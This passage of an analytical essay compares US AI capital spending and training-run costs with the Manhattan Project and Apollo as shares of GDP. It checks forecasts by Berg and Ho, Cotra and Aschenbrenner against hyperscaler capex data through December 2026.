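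0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's chips 30% better value than the last. An H100 provides 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. Chips achieve about 40% of their theoretical speed. The final 2 accounts for less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.

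Spending 0.8% of GDP a year for three years adds up to 2.4%, more than twice the total cost of the Manhattan Project. At the Manhattan Project's share of 0.4%, the training run would be half as large, at 6×10²⁸ FLOP, which is still almost 3,000 times the computation used for GPT-4.

Berg and Ho checked the result against Nvidia's data center revenue, which they multiplied by the US share of the world's AI computation and adjusted for depreciation over four years. They valued existing hardware at $99 billion and projected further purchases averaging $230 billion a year. The total would equal 27 million H100s, which they said could perform 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Using the speed and 40% utilization assumed in the first calculation, I get about 1.8×10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure of 2×10²⁹.

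The two estimates agree, which means American companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI as the country had spent on NASA at its peak. A government project of that size would therefore add little money. Its advantage would come from pooling computation, which Berg and Ho estimate would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much and bring progress forward by about a year.

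Their estimate of the power needed, 7.4 gigawatts, looks too low. At the 10,200 watts they assume for an eight-chip server, 27 million H100s would draw 34 gigawatts, or 38 with cooling. More efficient chips might halve that. They appear to have reached 7.4 gigawatts by also multiplying by the 40% utilization, but a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic uses much more than 40% of its maximum power. Without that step, the requirement is 18.5 gigawatts. Part of their argument that power would not be a bottleneck was that 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity was already planned for 2027, but that would cover less than half of the 18.5 gigawatts.

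Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support for a national project, which they neither predicted nor recommended. They warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that so much extra demand could raise prices. Developers would also need time for test runs before increasing a model's size so sharply, however much hardware they had.

### Apollo as the better model

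Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to using the Manhattan Project as the precedent. It was secret, military and devoted to one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They argue that a secret AGI project would lose public trust and could provoke a militarized race with China. They propose instead helping schools and small businesses adopt AI, funding safety research, and expanding the energy supply.

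The objection is about organization. Chessen and Martell give both programs the same cost, 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion today, although spending was that high only at its peak. Using Apollo as the model instead of the Manhattan Project raises the budget only if "Apollo" includes all of NASA's spending, as it does in Epoch AI's $244 billion figure.

However, their plan would affect how much of the money went to computation. They expect training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027, which would use a full year's budget at 0.4% of GDP and leave nothing for the schools, the safety research or the power plants.

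## AI spending up to December 2026 against the forecasts

Four American companies each expect to spend more than 0.4% of US GDP in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports expected spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. US GDP is about $32.3 trillion, so 0.4% of it is $129 billion. The company-wide totals include data centers abroad and Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate the four companies' spending on American AI.

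### Hyperscaler capex since 2019

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies. The table shows the yearly totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* as a share of US GDP. Vanguard's chart begins in 2020, so the 2019 row is calculated backward from Slok's figure of 0.3% of GDP.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | US GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
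| 2019 | About $65 billion | $21.5 trillion | 0.3% |
| 2020 | $97 billion | $21.4 trillion | 0.45% |
| 2021 | $131 billion | $23.7 trillion | 0.55% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | $26.0 trillion | 0.61% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $27.7 trillion | 0.56% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $29.2 trillion | 0.83% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $30.8 trillion | 1.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $777 billion | $32.3 trillion | 2.4% |
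| 2027 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion | $34 trillion | 3.2% |

The hyperscalers' capex passed 0.4% of GDP in 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of that year's increase was probably Amazon building warehouses for pandemic shopping. Their capex had therefore reached the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP before the AI boom began, and the boom has since roughly quadrupled it.

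Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual spending, but the year isn't over. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and Fitzgerald puts their combined guidance for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion, or 2.2% to 2.3% of GDP. They will reach that range if they spend $210 billion in the fourth quarter, as they did in the third. Forecasts rose sharply during the year. In February, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $646 billion for the hyperscalers.

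Totals for the same year differ because analysts count different companies and different kinds of spending. For 2025, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* reports $416 billion for four companies, while Voronoi reports $448 billion for five, including Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports nearly $500 billion for the same five. It uses company filings to count both cash spending and new finance leases, which are in effect purchases on credit. Microsoft acquired about a quarter of its 2025 infrastructure through such leases. Depending on the definition, 2025 spending was between 1.4% and 1.6% of GDP.

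Charts that compare projects in total dollars make the gap look much larger than these yearly shares do. The Manhattan Project's peak-year spending of $0.9 billion is about $16 billion in today's prices, so the four companies are spending roughly 45 times as much in 2026. As a share of GDP they are spending less than six times as much, because the economy is about eight times larger than it was in 1944. Running totals widen the gap further, because the four companies' lifetime capex, now over $2 trillion, covers a quarter of a century.

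### How much of it is American AI investment

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) makes the most careful attempt to isolate AI spending. Its economists subtracted each hyperscaler's 2022 capex, assuming that nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. They added spending by private AI companies, other listed firms and companies abroad, then used the locations of announced projects to estimate where the money is spent. They estimate AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion worldwide (0.9% of world GDP), including $581 billion in the United States (1.8% of US GDP). They expect US investment to reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

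Subtracting 2022 spending from the figures in the table above leaves nothing for 2023, 0.28% of GDP for 2024 and 0.83% for 2025. By this measure, AI investment probably passed the Manhattan Project's 0.4% in 2025, five years after total hyperscaler capex did. The method is crude because some of the growth would have happened without AI and some of the 2022 spending was already for AI.

As a check based on official statistics, Epoch AI estimates data-center investment by adding construction spending from the Census Bureau, an estimate for networking equipment, and business spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend. Goldman Sachs also cross-checked with government data and got just under $600 billion for the United States in 2026, so the two approaches give about the same level.

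Estimates differ on how much AI spending adds to growth. GDP counts only domestic production, so an imported chip adds to investment but not to GDP. Epoch AI finds that the rise in computer investment since mid-2023 closely tracks imports of AI chips. An economist quoted by Fortune attributed only 0.3 percentage points of growth to AI-related sectors in the first three quarters of 2025, when the economy grew by 2.5%. Hyperscaler capex rose by $175 billion that year, or 0.6% of GDP.

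Only the increase in spending over 2025 can add to GDP growth in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts spending of $805 billion for 2026, or 2.5% of GDP, but the increase is about half that, before subtracting imports and projects abroad. According to Blockport's *Hyperscaler AI Capex Could Add Up to 3% to U.S. GDP*, the former White House adviser David Sacks took the forecast to imply about 2.5 percentage points of extra growth, which counts the whole year's spending as if it were the increase.

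### Cotra's forecast for a single run

Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run, which is a tiny part of AI spending. She expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run that year, for xAI's Grok 4, cost $490 million, about half her central figure but well above her conservative one of $300 million. An earlier Epoch AI projection had the largest runs passing $1 billion by 2027, which would make her forecast about two years early.

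Her spending path implies $1.4 billion for 2026, but the evidence for this year is thinner. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost in Epoch AI's database, which as of July was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The database covers only some models, so the true record may be higher. In August, Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Patel didn't explain how he reached that figure, which may include experiments and salaries.

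Company budgets limit how much a single training run could have cost. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation in 2026, much of it to serve customers. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2024 the company spent around $5 billion on computation for research and development, of which only $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If a tenth of the entire 2026 budget went to final runs, they would cost $5 billion in total, or 0.015% of GDP.

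Cotra's ceiling on spending for a single training run, 1% of GDP, would be $323 billion in 2026. No run has come close enough to test it. Grok 4 cost less than 1/600 of the 2025 ceiling, and OpenAI's whole computing budget would cover less than a sixth of a run at the ceiling.

The OpenAI figures bear on how Cotra derived her ceiling. She allowed a project to cost 5% of GDP and assumed that the final training run would take a fifth of that, or 1% of GDP. If the run takes only a tenth, the ceiling falls to 0.5%. However, one company's spending in one year is weak evidence about a project hundreds of times larger, and a developer confident in its methods might spend a much larger share on the final run.

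Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), drawing on John Crox's comparison of them with Epoch AI's data. He found her "pretty close" on the growth of spending and the price of computation. Her large error was in algorithms, which she had assumed would improve by 30% a year but which had improved by about 200%. In an updated version of her model, the corrected growth rates bring the date for AGI forward from 2043 to 2030. The spending ceiling then has almost no effect on the forecast, because spending on her projected path wouldn't reach it until about 2042.

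### Aschenbrenner's forecast for the industry

Aschenbrenner's projection of $500 billion for AI investment in 2026 was too low. Goldman Sachs estimates $1 trillion worldwide, more than $500 billion of it in the United States. Aschenbrenner had expected annual investment to reach $1 trillion a year later, by 2027.

Goldman's forecast for 2028, 1.4% of world GDP, is roughly $1.8 trillion, close to his $2 trillion. For 2030 he projected total investment of $8 trillion, far more than the consensus in Vanguard's chart, which has hyperscaler capex levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

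Analysts' forecasts have been too low before, and Goldman's strategists think the consensus for 2027 is too low as well. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%, which would take spending by nine American and Chinese companies past $1.5 trillion. Still, that total would have to grow more than fivefold in three years to reach $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI argues that accelerating from the present level, already near $1 trillion a year, would take "dramatic economic changes."

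He was almost exactly right that the largest training cluster in 2026 would draw one gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. In September, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated that the computing equipment in Colossus 2, in Tennessee, draws 946 megawatts. Cooling would take the site past a gigawatt. Epoch AI still listed it as the world's largest AI data center in November. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so Colossus 2 probably cost around $36 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive cluster in June 2025 held just over $7 billion of hardware.

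A 100-day training run on all of Colossus 2 would cost about $3.3 billion, again assuming 9% of the cluster's cost. That is more than twice the 2026 figure on Cotra's path but only about a hundredth of her ceiling. Clusters have grown faster than the known runs on them because companies also need the chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't belong to the leading developers.

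### Federal spending

Aschenbrenner also predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, the United States has no public project of that kind, and Congress has not appropriated the trillions he described, though his deadline is still a year or two away. The closest project in scale is Stargate, which is privately funded. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that its backers, including OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, said they would start with $100 billion of the planned $500 billion.

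Federal AI spending has no single published total. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and civilian agencies spend a few billion more on AI research. Together these come to very roughly 0.05% of GDP, an eighth of the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4%, and little of the money pays for training large models. A project at that peak share would cost $129 billion a year. *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, from the investment firm Apollo, puts defense spending in 2025 at $917 billion, so such a project would equal about a seventh of the defense budget and be hard to hide.

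### Why companies could spend more

Companies have exceeded the government's record because they expect customers to pay them back. Neither General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, nor NASA could have offered Congress that prospect. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. He said of the capital spending required, "We can fund this plan."

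Expected revenue also lets companies spend money they don't have yet. Fitzgerald notes that investors bid for ten times as much of Google's 100-year bond as the company was selling. Meta owns only 20% of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the buildings once they open. According to the energy research firm BNEF, hyperscalers signed leases in the six months to March 2026 to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies, and these leases could be worth over $100 billion. The smaller companies used the contracts to secure construction loans, for which a half-built uranium plant with one possible customer would have been much poorer collateral.

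The companies are also all spending at once, each has reason to fear falling behind, and no legislature has to approve the total. S&P Global (2026) reports that five hyperscalers accounted for 13% of capex by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and that analysts expect 52% by 2028. The firms also started with unusually large cash reserves. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex in a year, three times the ratio at the height of the dot-com boom.

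### Whether the pace can last

Those reserves are shrinking. The four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google has nevertheless committed to $924 billion of future purchases. The companies will have to fund further growth in capex from higher revenue or borrowing.

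The Bank of England is worried about AI borrowing. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It could spread through the leases BNEF describes, for example. Most run for five years, much less than the life of the buildings and equipment, so a smaller cloud company could be left with the debt and no tenant.

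AI revenue is growing quickly from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 against total expenses of $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending on computation at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Annualized revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI was in the tens of billions of dollars in May, according to Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner had expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by the middle of 2026. If the two best-known sellers of AI are representative, revenue has fallen short of his forecast, though investment has exceeded it.

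The companies also expense these purchases over many years, which makes the gap easy to underestimate. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment that last six years, and the rest to data centers that last 7 to 40 years. If the four companies' $730 billion is split the same way and the buildings last 20 years, the 2026 purchases will add about $92 billion a year in depreciation, and the 2027 purchases will add more.

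None of this shows that a fall is near. Goldman Sachs tracks a set of leading indicators, such as the rental price of AI chips and imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, and in August all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from the case of Anthropic that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the leading developers plan to spend far more than their profits. That conclusion could date quickly, however, because lenders can change their minds faster than a company can find customers.

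Slok calculates that data-center capex is growing by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 points for American housing investment in its fastest years. He calculates that capex could shrink at a similar rate if demand is weaker than expected. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% in late 2008, causing a severe recession. At 0.85 points a year, capex would fall from 3.1% of GDP to the Manhattan Project's 0.4% in a little over three years.
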